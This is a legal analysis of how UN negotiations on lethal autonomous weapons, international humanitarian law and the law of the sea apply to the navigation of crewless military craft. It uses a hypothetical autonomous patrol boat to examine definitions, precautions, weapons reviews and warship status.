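Earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components. Sari takes this to mean that a component belonged to an autonomous weapon only if the weapon needed it to operate. A military weather station may send data to a missile battery, for example, but the battery can fire without the data, so the station would not have been part of the weapon. He argues that components can be "operating together" in a much looser way. In a network of sensors and weapons, one sensor may find a target, another may confirm it and any of several weapons may attack it. The combination can change from one attack to the next, so it may be impossible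 to list its components in advance. He adds that the definition depends on capability, so a component might count merely because it could contribute.

The Chair introduced the new wording on 31 August and said, according to a United Nations transcript, that it "ultimately conveys the same meaning" as the old. He preferred it because delegations understood the old phrase, "functionally integrated", differently and because that phrase translated badly. The delegations' reactions suggest that they did not all understand the new wording in the same way either. Israel welcomed the change because it had found the old phrase ambiguous and potentially too broad. South Africa welcomed it because the new wording covered functions that a system carries out as part of "a broader set of systems and capabilities". Israel thus seems to have expected a narrower definition and South Africa a wider one.

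Australia had said that the text was not meant to cover decision-support systems that only provide information to an autonomous weapon. If everyone shared that view, most of Sari's concern would disappear. But the Chair's recorded understanding of 4 September did not include that view.

The patrol boat uses its radar to avoid ferries and also sends the radar picture ashore. The navy could connect that picture to a missile battery that can select and attack ships by itself. Under the old wording, the radar would not have counted as part of the weapon as long as the battery could fire without it. On Sari's reading of the new wording, the radar becomes part of an autonomous weapon when its data help the battery find a target, and perhaps as soon as it is able to help. The boat's own gun would depend on its operator as much as before.

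Sari's argument is persuasive for a radar or camera that serves both navigation and targeting. It is much weaker for the autopilot, which brings the radar close enough to detect the target but does not identify, select or engage anything. If that were enough to include the autopilot in the definition, the engine would have to be included too. The change of wording makes little difference for a loitering munition, because it searches for targets by flying and its navigation software would count under either version.

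If a navigation component does count, that would only mean that it belongs to a system covered by the measures in the rest of the text and that lawyers may have to include it in a weapons review. It would not mean that a person has to steer by hand.

### How limits on movement come back in

The measures for human control are where navigation matters most. In GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft of 18 December, states "should" take several steps to ensure human judgement and control over autonomous weapons. Four of them affect movement:

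- limit the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements;
- prevent the system from significantly modifying its own mission parameters without human intervention;
- make sure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself;
- confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

None of this would require a person to steer, but the limits on area work only if the weapon's position estimate is accurate.

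The limit on the number of engagements would force a reusable craft to stop and wait for a human after a set number of attacks, which limits on area and time would not do. Without it, an autonomous version of the patrol boat could attack one vessel after another until it ran out of ammunition, all within its permitted area and on a single night. A munition that explodes on impact doesn't need this limit because it can attack only once.

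By the final session, the draft's wording was weaker. In the United Nations transcript of the debate on these measures, Bangladesh complains that expressions such as "can limit" risked turning essential safeguards into options. The ICRC explained that the word "can" meant users would have to be able to take some of the measures, but would not necessarily have to take them. A commander might then need a weapon that allows a boundary to be set, but not be required to set one. The ICRC accepted this as a bare minimum and insisted that all the measures were necessary for every autonomous weapon. Canada disagreed, saying the measures were not cumulative obligations.

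These measures apply only to weapons that meet the description in paragraph 25. The patrol boat's operator sets a boundary because the navy's procedures or common sense require it, and the navy could remove it without conflicting with the United Nations text.

### What the group cut

*‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21, compares the final report with the draft of June 2026 and finds that many safeguards had been removed, including the limit on the number of engagements. In the final session, the ICRC, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt had asked for this limit to be restored, and the ICRC's delegate rejected the view that it merely duplicated the wording on the scale of an operation. The article does not list the limits on area and duration among the removed safeguards.

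The draft also lost a clause that prohibited the use of an autonomous weapon if nobody could anticipate and limit its effects as IHL requires. The ICRC (2026) had specifically supported the clause in an August working paper because it put into practice the existing bans on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. Israel wanted to keep only the word "limit". It argued that the law requires a reasonable effort to assess the expected harm from the available information, but does not require that someone be able to foresee the weapon's effects for its use to be lawful. The United States considered the clause redundant because another paragraph already allowed states to use these weapons only in accordance with international law. Austria answered that the clause had been in the draft for a long time without objection.

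This clause would have mattered for navigation. Suppose a munition searches for lorries with software that recognises them well, but jamming can push it many kilometres off its route and into a town. Its users could not anticipate where it would attack. Existing law may well prohibit such an attack anyway, so the American objection has some force. But an explicit clause would have made it harder for a government to test the recognition software and ignore the navigation.

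The group also dropped a requirement that an autonomous weapon be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Russia, India and Israel said that terms such as "traceable" and "explainable" were unclear. A representative of the University of Nottingham offered definitions, under which traceability meant recording a system's inputs, outputs and behaviour so that someone could reconstruct them. Türkiye said that absolute predictability was an unrealistic standard for systems that learn, and Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for it. Italy argued that traceability and explainability help to prevent unintended engagements.

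Traceability would be especially useful after an accident that involved both steering and targeting. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators had to work out from debris why a drone had exploded short of the propane tanks it was apparently looking for. A record of its position estimates, camera images and chosen course might have shown whether the navigation or the recognition software had failed. An explosion could destroy such a record, but a weapon with a working communications link could transmit part of it before impact.

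The Chair removed a paragraph on manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling and transferring weapons that have no lawful use. According to another United Nations transcript, he explained on 3 September that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but did not block the report.

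Hankyoreh 21 also reports that the text no longer includes a clause on reviewing changes to existing weapons. In the December version, that clause covered changes that significantly affected identification, selection and engagement or the weapon's "anticipated effects". A new navigation system that let a munition fly twice as far, or reach a city it could not reach before, could have counted as a change to "anticipated effects" even if the munition still recognised targets in the same way.

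Austria later complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. Such demands were predictable because the report needed consensus, so it could contain only what the least willing government would accept. For the same reason, the absence of a safeguard from the report is not evidence that most governments opposed it.

### Türkiye's statement on navigation

The clause on mission parameters is the part of the text closest to everyday navigation, because a route or a patrol area could count as a parameter. In December 2025 the clause barred a system from "significantly" modifying its parameters by itself. By the summer "significantly" had become "substantially", and on 3 September the Chair replaced that with "material", which he considered less ambiguous.

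All three words leave the same uncertainty about what counts as changing the mission. An autonomous boat that turns to avoid a ferry inside its patrol area has not changed its mission, while one that extends the area by 50 km to follow a suspicious vessel clearly has. It is less clear whether the mission has changed if a storm blocks the planned route and the boat takes another inside its area that passes close to a fishing fleet, because it will meet many more civilians than its operator expected.

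On the afternoon of 4 September, a few hours before the group adopted the report, Türkiye stated for the record its understanding that paragraph 36(d) did not rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human had authorised beforehand, "including for self-protection and navigation". It added that references to control and human judgement should not be read as requiring constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Few if any other delegations seem to have mentioned navigation that week.

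This is a sensible reading for navigation. If every new course counted as a change to the mission, an autonomous weapon could hardly move without contacting its operator, and states would have unintentionally drafted a ban on autonomous navigation. Türkiye's condition that a human must have authorised the parameters also matters. Its statement covers a boat that finds its own way around a storm inside the patrol area, but not one that leaves the area.

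Self-protection is more contentious. It could mean turning away from an incoming missile, which is still navigation, but it could also mean shooting at the missile or at the boat that launched it. The statement treats self-protection and navigation alike, although only navigation is normally harmless. A government could use its wording to justify a boat that opens fire by itself on anyone who comes too close, as long as someone had authorised this in advance.

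The statement is also only Türkiye's view. The Chair promised to include it in the record but did not say whether he agreed, and no other delegation commented before he suspended the meeting. Their silence does not make it the group's view, but it suggests that nobody present found the remark about navigation alarming enough to answer.

Sources conflict on what happened to the clause. Hankyoreh 21 lists it among the provisions that disappeared from the final report. But Türkiye was interpreting a clause about mission parameters that same afternoon, and said its statement was based on paragraphs the group had already agreed. The paragraph numbers are also consistent with the clause having survived until then. The Chair's change to "material" the day before was in paragraph 37(d), and the paragraph on legal reviews had moved from 38 to 37 by the time Türkiye spoke, so 37(d) would have become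 36(d). Delegates may have deleted the clause that evening, but it seems more likely that they had reworded it so much that the magazine counted the June version as lost.

If the clause has been removed, the text contains no specific rule against a weapon that changes its own boundary, and Türkiye's statement is an interpretation of wording that is no longer there. The general requirement of control would still apply, and a boundary gives people little control if the weapon can move it.

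### "Control and human judgement"

For most of the negotiations, the drafts called for "human judgement and control". The final text instead requires "control and human judgement". Some delegations strongly disliked the change because "human" may now describe only "judgement".

In 2025, Pakistan had defined human judgement as deciding legal questions, such as whether a target is lawful and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. It had defined human control as the ability to act on those decisions by starting an attack, stopping it or changing its target. According to Hankyoreh 21, Portugal and Pakistan feared that the new word order would allow a machine to exercise control. Greece, Canada and Panama also preferred the old wording but were willing to accept the change. Greece was willing because the rest of the paragraph made clear that humans exercise control.

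Israel supported the new order. It said that "human judgement and control", as a single concept, suggests ongoing human control over the system while it operates. In its view, humans can also exercise judgement through design, operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate the weapon. The United Kingdom argued that human mechanisms are only one part of a set of controls, and that human judgement is what has to remain. This is consistent with British policy since 2013, under which people can exercise control by setting parameters.

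The old and new wordings apply differently to the same boat if it has a geofence, a boundary stored in its software at which it turns around. Under the new wording, the geofence easily counts as a form of control, and the operator who decided where to draw it supplied the judgement. Under the old wording, critics could more easily have asked whether any human was in control when the boat turned.

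Ireland had proposed that humans should keep the capacity to give effect to their judgement throughout the system's operation. This would have severely restricted the movement of autonomous weapons that travel beyond radio range, since nobody could change their course or call them back. Singapore objected that constant control contradicts the idea of autonomy and that a human cannot usefully intervene when air defences have only seconds to react. The second objection is sound for air defence, but it applies less to a munition that cruises for three hours, because a human would have plenty of time to intervene if there were a connection.

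The ICRC took a position that avoids much of this dispute. It said that IHL does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon system itself, but does require humans to control the weapon's effects in a specific attack. Under this test, nobody has to approve a turn that leaves the effects unchanged. But an autonomous weapon's turn from an empty road onto a crowded one may change them completely, and in that case the human responsible for the attack needs some way to prevent the turn. The test is more useful than either word order because it gives a reason for treating two turns by the same machine differently.

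### The Review Conference and the wider discussion of military AI

The group recommended that the treaty's Review Conference, which met from 16 to 20 November 2026, endorse the text and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Governments were far apart at a preparatory meeting in September, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria wanted to start negotiating a protocol and said that another mandate merely to deliberate would not settle anything. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions, wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion, and thought that each state should choose its own forms of human control.

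Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) argued that the report was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, although it did not reflect all the progress made. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that diplomats at the conference could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban. The Secretary-General had called for a treaty by 2026, according to UNODA's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Paragraph 25 remains a working description that governments can change, and there are no treaty negotiations in which they would have to settle which navigation components it covers.

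The United Nations discusses military AI in general separately from LAWS. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in the military domain and asked the Secretary-General for a report focusing on areas other than LAWS. Software that only steers a boat fits more naturally into that discussion than into the one in Geneva. So does AI that helps a human operator, such as UNODA's example of a vision system that highlights notable objects but cannot respond to them. The patrol boat could have both kinds of software and still be outside paragraph 25.

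## What the laws of war require when a machine moves itself

IHL still applies to a boat that falls outside paragraph 25 whenever the boat is used in an armed conflict. The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. They require armed forces to take care that the boat does not harm civilians, but they do not require anyone to steer it. Part of the duty of care applies long before anyone has chosen a target.

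Most of these rules apply only during an armed conflict. The exception is the weapons review, a legal check that governments must carry out before adopting a new weapon, whether or not they are at war. On a peacetime patrol, the ordinary rules for vessels govern the boat's movements.

### Constant care

Article 57 of the Protocol lists the precautions that armed forces must take to protect civilians. Under its first paragraph, "constant care shall be taken to spare the civilian population" in the conduct of military operations. The second paragraph is more detailed but covers only attacks, which the Protocol defines as acts of violence against the adversary. Turning to avoid a ferry is not an act of violence, so Article 57 applies to such steering only if "military operations" includes it and the first paragraph creates a duty of its own.

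The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol defines military operations as "any movements, manoeuvres and other activities whatsoever" that armed forces carry out with a view to combat. In *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* (2006), Quéguiner, then a legal adviser at the ICRC, counts troop movements, deployments and retreats before combat as military operations. He concludes that the first paragraph can create concrete obligations independently of the rest of the article.

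One objection is that Article 57 is headed "Precautions in attack", which suggests that all of it concerns attacks. Quéguiner replies that the first paragraph connects the general duty to distinguish civilians from military targets with the detailed precautions. That does not fully answer the objection, since a connecting paragraph need not have a wider scope than what follows it. The wording is better evidence that the first paragraph covers more than attacks. The drafters wrote "military operations" in that paragraph and "attacks" in the next, and Article 44 refers to a "military operation preparatory to an attack". The British *Manual of the Law of Armed Conflict* gives that phrase a wide meaning that includes deployments. Article 44 is about how fighters must distinguish themselves from civilians, so it cannot settle the meaning of Article 57, but it does show that a military operation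 in this treaty can take place before an attack.

In a post on the ICRC's blog (ICRC, 2018), the legal scholars Chris Jenks and Rain Liivoja applied the duty of constant care to functions such as navigation. They argued that forces must design and use autonomous vehicles with civilians' safety in mind, so that a driverless supply vehicle does not run people over and an uncrewed aircraft does not crash into civilian property when it loses its communications link. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, agrees, although he rejects most proposals for special limits on autonomous weapons. A reader commenting on the blog post was less sure that the duty extends to autonomous logistics.

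The words "with a view to combat" set an outer limit. An armed patrol in wartime falls within it, and a driverless lorry taking ammunition to the front probably does too. A driverless bus at a base far from the fighting probably does not.

A study group of the International Law Association, which Jenks and Liivoja quote, described constant care as a duty to reduce risks and exercise due diligence, so not every accident violates it. For the patrol boat, the duty would mean testing the collision-avoidance software in traffic as dense as the strait's, choosing a safe lost-link rule, and keeping the boat in port if its steering has a known fault. Experts whom Jensen quotes on cyber operations also concluded that the duty requires awareness of the situation at all times. An operator who has lost contact with the boat cannot have that awareness, so the navy has to take more precautions beforehand.

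Suppose a fleet spends 100,000 hours a year at sea, and its boats would hit civilian craft four times a year if steered remotely, partly because of video delay, but only once if they steered themselves. Jenks and Liivoja suggest that, at some point, constant care would arguably oblige a state that already had the safer machines to use them. A pledge that someone would always steer could then conflict with the law. They see a similar risk in a future treaty that restricted some kinds of autonomy while the Protocol required others, but they do not think the CCW talks should cover navigation, because the CCW is about weapons.

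### A different standard at sea

The detailed rules in Article 57 mainly protect civilians on land. They apply to naval operations that may affect people or property ashore, but do not otherwise change the law of naval warfare. When the patrol boat is in the middle of a strait, the article's fourth paragraph applies instead. It requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses in military operations at sea or in the air.

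The *Tallinn Manual*, a study of how international law applies to cyber warfare, treats this as a different standard from the "all feasible precautions" required on land. The difference is hard to define in practice, and a navy that sent a boat with a known steering fault through a fishing fleet would surely fail both standards. For navigation, it matters more that the fourth paragraph also refers to "military operations", so it applies even without an attack. If the boat entered a harbour, where it could ram a pier or fire bullets into the waterfront, the land rules would apply as well.

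### When navigation becomes part of an attack

The people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose weapons and tactics that minimise harm to civilians, and must not attack if they expect that harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage.

An attack by the patrol boat begins, at the earliest, when its operator decides to fire, but a navigation fault can still undermine that decision. Suppose a warship reports the coordinates of a hostile speedboat, but the patrol boat's estimate of its own position is off by 800 metres. The boat points its camera at the wrong patch of sea, where there is a small, fast civilian boat, and the operator sees roughly what the warship described. Quéguiner explains that the duty to verify does not demand certainty or the most advanced equipment, but that a commander in doubt must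 get more information before attacking. An operator who knows that someone is jamming satellite signals has reason for doubt, and checking the boat's position against a lighthouse or a radar bearing would be an easy precaution.

The ICRC argues that an attack by a weapon that selects its own targets begins when a person activates the weapon, because that is the last time a person can judge whether the attack will be lawful. On this view, navigation is part of the attack throughout a loitering munition's search, and the detailed precautions apply to its route, boundary and position estimate. The same navigation software on the patrol boat would mostly come under the more general duty of care. The ICRC acknowledges that others disagree about when an attack begins.

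Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that when users activate a weapon, they cannot yet complete their duty to verify. Part of that duty is to establish which particular person or object the weapon will hit, and nobody knows that until the weapon has found something. That part must therefore be done during the flight, and if there is no radio link by then, only the machine can do it.

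#### Indiscriminate attacks

IHL also bans indiscriminate attacks, including those with a weapon that its users cannot direct at a specific military target or whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires. According to the ICRC, users of a guided munition can judge whether an attack is lawful only if they understand how the munition's guidance works and how it will respond to countermeasures such as GPS spoofing.

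Suppose a munition is aimed at an ammunition depot 500 metres from the nearest houses. With a satellite signal, it lands within about 5 metres of its aim point. If jamming leaves it with only inertial sensors, drift may carry it 800 metres off, among the houses. A planner who knows about the jamming and launches anyway can hardly claim to be directing the weapon at the depot. If nobody could reasonably have foreseen the jamming, the same miss might not violate this rule, because the legality of a planner's decision depends on the information reasonably available at the time.

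Some weapons are indiscriminate by nature, which makes them unlawful in any attack. The test is whether forces can use the weapon lawfully in its normal or expected circumstances. A long-range munition that depends entirely on satellite signals might pass that test in a war with little jamming but fail it in one like Ukraine's. Better navigation could therefore make a weapon lawful without changes to its warhead or target recognition.

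### Calling off an attack after the link fails

Article 57 requires an attack to be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. When a weapon has no link to its operator, new information about the target may not reach anyone. An overly literal reading of the rule would therefore give forces a reason to remove the radio, since they could then avoid the duty to cancel or suspend.

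Jensen accepts that nobody can call back a shell or some missiles after launch, but he writes that every autonomous weapon must be able to cancel or suspend an attack based on information it receives or gathers itself. He regards this partly as a design requirement, which lawyers and engineers should check during the weapons review.

Like the United Nations draft of December 2025, the ICRC wants people to be able to deactivate an autonomous weapon in time, or the weapon to destroy or neutralise itself. But the ICRC goes further, saying that such a mechanism would not be enough by itself. The attacker might still have to choose another weapon if a feasible alternative would let a person intervene. A 1907 convention set a precedent for such mechanisms by requiring certain naval mines to become harmless once the people who laid them had lost control of them.

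The length of time without contact seems important. A drone that loses its link 30 seconds before hitting the truck its pilot chose is not very different from a missile. If a loitering munition loses its link and then searches for a target for three hours, a great deal can change, and its users can't tell it to stop as they could have with a working link. When the patrol boat's link fails, there is no attack to cancel because its gun cannot fire.

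### What lawyers review before a weapon enters service

Article 36 of the Protocol requires a party to review any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" that it studies, develops, buys or adopts. The party must determine whether using it would, in some or all circumstances, break the Protocol or any other applicable international law.

The lawyers first have to decide whether the item is a weapon, means or method of warfare, terms the Protocol does not define. A weapon is usually understood as something that causes harm. "Means of warfare" is broader and can include the vehicle or equipment a force uses to deliver harm. A method is a way of using weapons or means. The patrol boat's gun is a weapon, and the armed boat is probably a means of warfare. The boat's autopilot, considered alone, is neither. But a loitering munition's autopilot belongs in the review of the munition, because the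 munition could not find or hit anything without it.

Governments differ on what counts as a new means of warfare requiring review under Article 36. In a reservation recorded in NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Land Operations* (2016), Germany stated that it did not consider unmanned aircraft systems to be "new means" under that article. It gave no reason, but may have thought that an aircraft without a crew is still an aircraft. By that reasoning, removing the crew from a patrol boat would not require a review, but fitting it with a new kind of weapon would.

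Sari's reading of "operating together" in EJIL: Talk! could extend the duty to review in the opposite direction. A state might have to review equipment that is neither a weapon nor a means of warfare, such as the patrol boat's radar if it supplied data to an autonomous missile battery. Sari doesn't claim that governments intended this.

The lawyers have good reason to examine the radar's data, because an 800-metre error in the boat's position would shift every ship's reported position by 800 metres. Reviewing every sensor that might someday help a weapon would be unmanageable, but they could review the missile battery together with the data it will receive, without reviewing the boat as a weapon. The United Nations definition does not change the meaning of Article 36, though it may influence how governments read it.

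Reviewers next establish how the weapon will behave in the conditions its users expect. For navigation, those conditions include traffic, bad weather, jamming and lost links. Reviewers can then approve the weapon, reject it or attach limits, such as keeping a munition out of areas where it could not determine its position. If the weapon is too unpredictable for them to tell how it will behave, the ICRC considers that it cannot be used lawfully.

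#### Software updates

According to the ICRC, states must carry out a new review if a modification alters a weapon's function or effects. Under that test, some updates to navigation software would require a new review and others would not.

| Update | New weapons review? |
|---|---|
| Corrected charts for the patrol boat | No |
| A smoother way of passing ferries | Probably not, though the navy should test it |
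| Threat labels for the gun's operator, added to the collision-avoidance camera | Arguably, because they could affect which vessels the operator fires at |
| Map matching that lets a munition cross a jammed area and reach a city | Yes, because its likely effects on civilians change |
| A lost-link rule that tells a munition to keep searching instead of destroying itself | Yes, because it can now attack when nobody can stop it |

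The general test also covers effects, and both updates change those. A defence ministry might still resist the last two answers, because the ICRC's example for autonomous weapons is a change that affects how the weapon selects or engages targets, and neither update changes the recognition software.

### Countries outside the Protocol

The United States and Israel are not parties to Additional Protocol I. Neither are India, Pakistan, Türkiye and Singapore, whose armed boats resemble the one in this example. All six states are still bound by customary law, the rules that states follow because they accept them as legally binding.

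Constant care is probably one of those rules. The Lieber Institute's *Algorithms of Care* cites the Kupreškić case, in which the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia found that no state seemed to contest the duty, including states that had not ratified the Protocol. The ICRC's study of customary law also extends the duty to civil wars. However, a speaker at a round table published by the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL, 2021) cautioned that states disagree about the exact scope and wording of the customary rule on precautions. A state outside the Protocol could therefore accept that it must protect civilians but dispute that the duty covers a boat in transit.

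Weapons reviews depend more on national policy. Article 36 binds only the Protocol's parties, but the United States requires legal reviews under its own defence directives, and its law of war manual also covers them. At sea, the American naval handbook uses the same "all reasonable precautions" standard as the Protocol. An American patrol boat would thus face much the same legal questions as a British one, although the Defense Department could rewrite some of the rules that apply to it.

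### Does the law require human control?

Article 57 requires an analysis before and during an attack, but Jensen argues that nothing in the text reserves that analysis for people. The US Defense Department's general counsel, Paul Ney, took a similar position in 2019, saying there was "nothing intrinsically valuable" about operating a weapon manually. He saw human control as a useful way to comply with the law but not an end in itself. Jensen would judge a weapon by whether it applies the law as well as possible, rather than by whether it matches a human.

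The ICRC derives its limits on an autonomous weapon's targets, area and duration from the duty of "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to judge whether the attack is lawful. The Geneva Academy, a Swiss research centre, has proposed a stricter requirement that humans actively control every individual attack, continuously or at least at frequent intervals. That would rule out a munition that searches for three hours without contact with an operator, but it would not require anyone to steer a boat that is not attacking.

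States are divided too. Greece and Germany have supported the view that IHL requires some human control over selecting and engaging targets. The British government told the Geneva talks in 2019 that it wanted human control throughout a weapon's life, and that looking only at critical functions was unlikely to ensure this. It also said that direct human involvement in "every detailed action of a system or platform" might be neither practical nor desirable. This position suits navigation quite well, since someone would be responsible for how the boat steers without having to approve each turn.

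Jensen is right that the treaty never mentions human control, and the way it assigns duties also supports his argument. It gives people who plan or decide on attacks only the duties to verify targets, choose suitable weapons and refrain from disproportionate attacks. It does not specify who must take constant care or cancel an attack, so a machine could perhaps perform part of those duties.

Jensen's argument is weaker on responsibility. He argues that autonomous weapons leave no gap in accountability because the commanders who send them into battle, and the people who develop and approve them, are answerable. But if those people are answerable for verifying the target, they need to know enough about what the weapon will do to be able to verify it. He also borrows an example from the researcher Merel Ekelhof, in which an F-16 pilot bombs a target in bad weather without seeing it, relying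 on a briefing and the aircraft's computers. A targeting team that included a lawyer had already examined the target, so the example shows that the person who releases a weapon need not make the legal judgement, but not that nobody has to.

The duty to avoid excessive harm is another difficulty. Engineers can measure how often software mistakes a lorry for a tank, but there are no agreed answers for how much civilian harm a given military advantage justifies. It is therefore hard to see how anyone could show that software applied this rule better than a commander. Jensen claims only that the law would allow a machine that could do so, not that current machines can.

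The ICRC's reasoning also has a gap, because the text implies that people must make certain judgements but not that they must remain in control of the weapon afterwards. A commander who knows that an area holds only enemy warships may have made all the judgements the law requires before launch. The limits on area and duration come from a practical argument about what a person can foresee. The argument is persuasive, but it will give different limits for the open sea and for a city. The ICRC acknowledges that states disagree about which limits existing law contains, and it wants a new treaty partly to settle the matter.

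International humanitarian law is best read as requiring people to judge an attack and answer for it, which in practice limits what they may leave to a machine. It probably does not require a person to approve each shot, and it clearly does not require a person to steer the machine.

### Where pledges and the law come apart

Two wartime uses of the patrol boat show how far a pledge can differ from the law. In the first, the navy closes an area to civilian ships and checks that none remain. It then lets the boat attack enemy warships there by itself for an hour, while an operator watches and can stop it. This could well be lawful, because warships are military targets by nature, the area is small, the time is short, and someone has judged the likely effects in advance. But it would break a promise that a person will authorise every shot.

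In the second case, an operator still controls the gun. The navy is short of boats, so it sends this one through a fishing fleet at night with collision-avoidance software that it has tested only in open water. The boat sinks a fishing vessel and two people drown. Nobody fired a shot, so the navy would not have broken a pledge about lethal force or about selecting and attacking targets. But it would have trouble showing that it had taken all reasonable precautions, and the operator's control of the gun would not be a defense.

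If the second accident happened in peacetime, IHL would not apply, and the families of the dead would have to rely on the ordinary rules for vessels at sea.

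## Rules of the sea, the air and the road for crewless military craft

The ordinary rules for vessels bind navies as well as commercial ships. They govern safe movement rather than the use of force, but some come closer to requiring a human at the helm than any pledge on human control does. The rules of the air and the road contain similar requirements but exempt armed forces much more freely.

### Does a warship need people on board?

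Article 29 of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), the treaty that governs most uses of the oceans, sets the conditions a ship must meet to count as a warship. The ship must belong to a state's armed forces and carry the outward marks of its nationality. A commissioned officer whose name appears in the service list must command it. It must also be "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline".

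The patrol boat can easily fly a naval flag. RSIS (2024) doubts that such a craft is a ship, because Article 94 requires ships to have crews. But Article 94 requires a crew suitable in number for the type of ship and its equipment, and a navy could argue that the suitable number is zero. According to *From technology to law*, a paper on sea drones in armed conflict, scholars generally agree that a craft can be a ship with nobody aboard.

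Lawyers disagree much more about whether sailors ashore can be the crew. *From technology to law* accepts that an officer can command from elsewhere, but concludes that "manned by a crew" means the crew must be on board. The US Navy's handbook on the law of naval operations says that neither the commander nor the crew has to be on board. The 2025 *Newport Manual*, a guide to the law of naval warfare, agrees and accepts that warships may be autonomous.

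The history of the definition supports the American side. The Conversation's *How uncrewed boats are changing the way wars are fought at sea* traces it to a 1907 convention on converting merchant ships into warships. The drafters assumed that crews would be aboard. They wanted sailors to answer to the state because they were worried about privateering, in which governments licensed private ships to attack enemy trade. An operator at a naval base answers to the state as fully as a sailor on deck does.

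This makes the American reading more convincing for the patrol boat. Article 29 does not specify where the crew must be, and it is hard to see why an officer may command the boat remotely if sailors may not operate it remotely. Ordinary usage supports the opposing reading, since few people in 1982 would have called an empty ship "manned". Few governments have taken a clear position. Australia classifies remote and autonomous craft as "naval vessels", a broader category than warships, and Ukraine does not appear to have registered its attack boats as ships.

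Even on the American reading, Article 29 requires the boat's operators to be under military discipline, which human-control pledges do not. *From technology to law* argues that a craft run only by civilians or contractors would not meet this requirement. If the navy paid the manufacturer to operate the boat at night, a human would still order every shot, but the boat might no longer be a warship. Lawfare raises the related question of how far a remote commander remains responsible for a crewless US naval vessel if a civilian mariner aboard can override the vessel's orders.

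When the patrol boat loses its link and sails home, nobody is operating it, even remotely. It would be odd if a warship lost its status whenever its radio failed and regained it when the link returned. Supporters of remote crewing must therefore mean that a disciplined crew has to be responsible for the boat, even when nobody is steering it. On that view, Article 29 requires a crew but allows autonomous navigation.

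### What a navy loses without warship status

A warship is immune from other states' jurisdiction, so a foreign coastguard may not board or seize it. A crewless vessel that did not count as a warship would still have much of this protection, because UNCLOS also protects other government ships on non-commercial service. In December 2016 a Chinese navy crew took a US Navy underwater drone out of the water near the Philippines. The Pentagon demanded it back as a "sovereign immune vessel" without calling it a warship, and China returned it within days.

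The right of passage is less secure. Ships of all states have a right of innocent passage through another country's territorial sea, which can extend about 22 km from the coast, but weapons do not. If the patrol boat's automatic route home crossed a neighbour's waters, the navy could defend the crossing as the passage of a ship. If the boat were legally a weapon, the neighbour could treat the crossing as a violation of its sovereignty, or possibly as an unlawful use of force. The lost-link rule could therefore cause a diplomatic incident even if nobody decided to send the boat there.

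In wartime, only warships may exercise belligerent rights, such as enforcing a blockade or stopping and searching merchant ships. *From technology to law* argues that a state could still use a craft that is not a warship as a weapon, much as it uses a torpedo. If the patrol boat is not a warship, its gun could therefore still be lawful to use, but the boat could not lawfully capture a merchant ship. It would also struggle to search one, because it has no crew to send aboard.

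The same article proposes that future law should require crewless attack craft to neutralise themselves within an hour of losing contact with their operators, as certain naval mines must. This makes sense for boats full of explosives but could be dangerous for the patrol boat. At 50 km/h, a boat that lost contact more than 50 km from port would have to disable itself before it got home, and would then drift in a shipping lane.

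### Lookout, speed and avoiding action

The International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, adopted in 1972, apply to warships as well as civilian vessels, with some exceptions for matters such as the position of lights. Three of the rules matter most here:

- Every vessel must at all times keep a proper lookout "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means".
- It must travel at a safe speed, which means one at which it can avoid a collision and stop in time.
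- Any action to avoid a collision must be clear and early, if circumstances allow.

Software can handle much of this. For example, when two power-driven vessels cross, the one with the other on its starboard (right-hand) side must normally keep out of the way, and a computer can work out from radar which vessel that is.

Software may even be able to steer a boat safely at a higher speed than a remote operator can. Suppose the patrol boat is doing 50 km/h and needs 150 metres to stop. In mist, its cameras detect a small wooden boat 200 metres ahead. If the software reacts in two seconds, the patrol boat travels 28 metres before it starts to slow and stops after about 178 metres. If an operator has a three-second video delay and takes another five seconds to react, the patrol boat travels 111 metres before it starts to slow. It then needs 261 metres in total to stop, so it hits the wooden boat.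 For the operator to stop it in time, the patrol boat would have to be travelling at no more than about 42 km/h.

But this comparison assumes that the software recognises the wooden boat. If it mistakes the boat for a wave, its fast reactions are useless.

It seems more reasonable to read the lookout rule by its purpose, a full appraisal of the risk of collision, than to infer from the words "sight and hearing" that only a person can be a lookout. Cameras and microphones could serve that purpose if they detect what a competent sailor would. Microphones matter because a vessel in fog generally has to slow down when a fog signal seems to come from ahead.

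Rule 2 is harder to program. It requires the precautions that are part of "the ordinary practice of seamen" and allows departures from the other rules to avoid immediate danger. A sailor might see how two fishing boats are moving, realise they have a net between them, and go around both. Software that had never encountered this situation could follow every right-of-way rule and still steer into the net. Rule 2 also keeps the owner, master and crew responsible for neglect, so a navy could not avoid responsibility by blaming the software.

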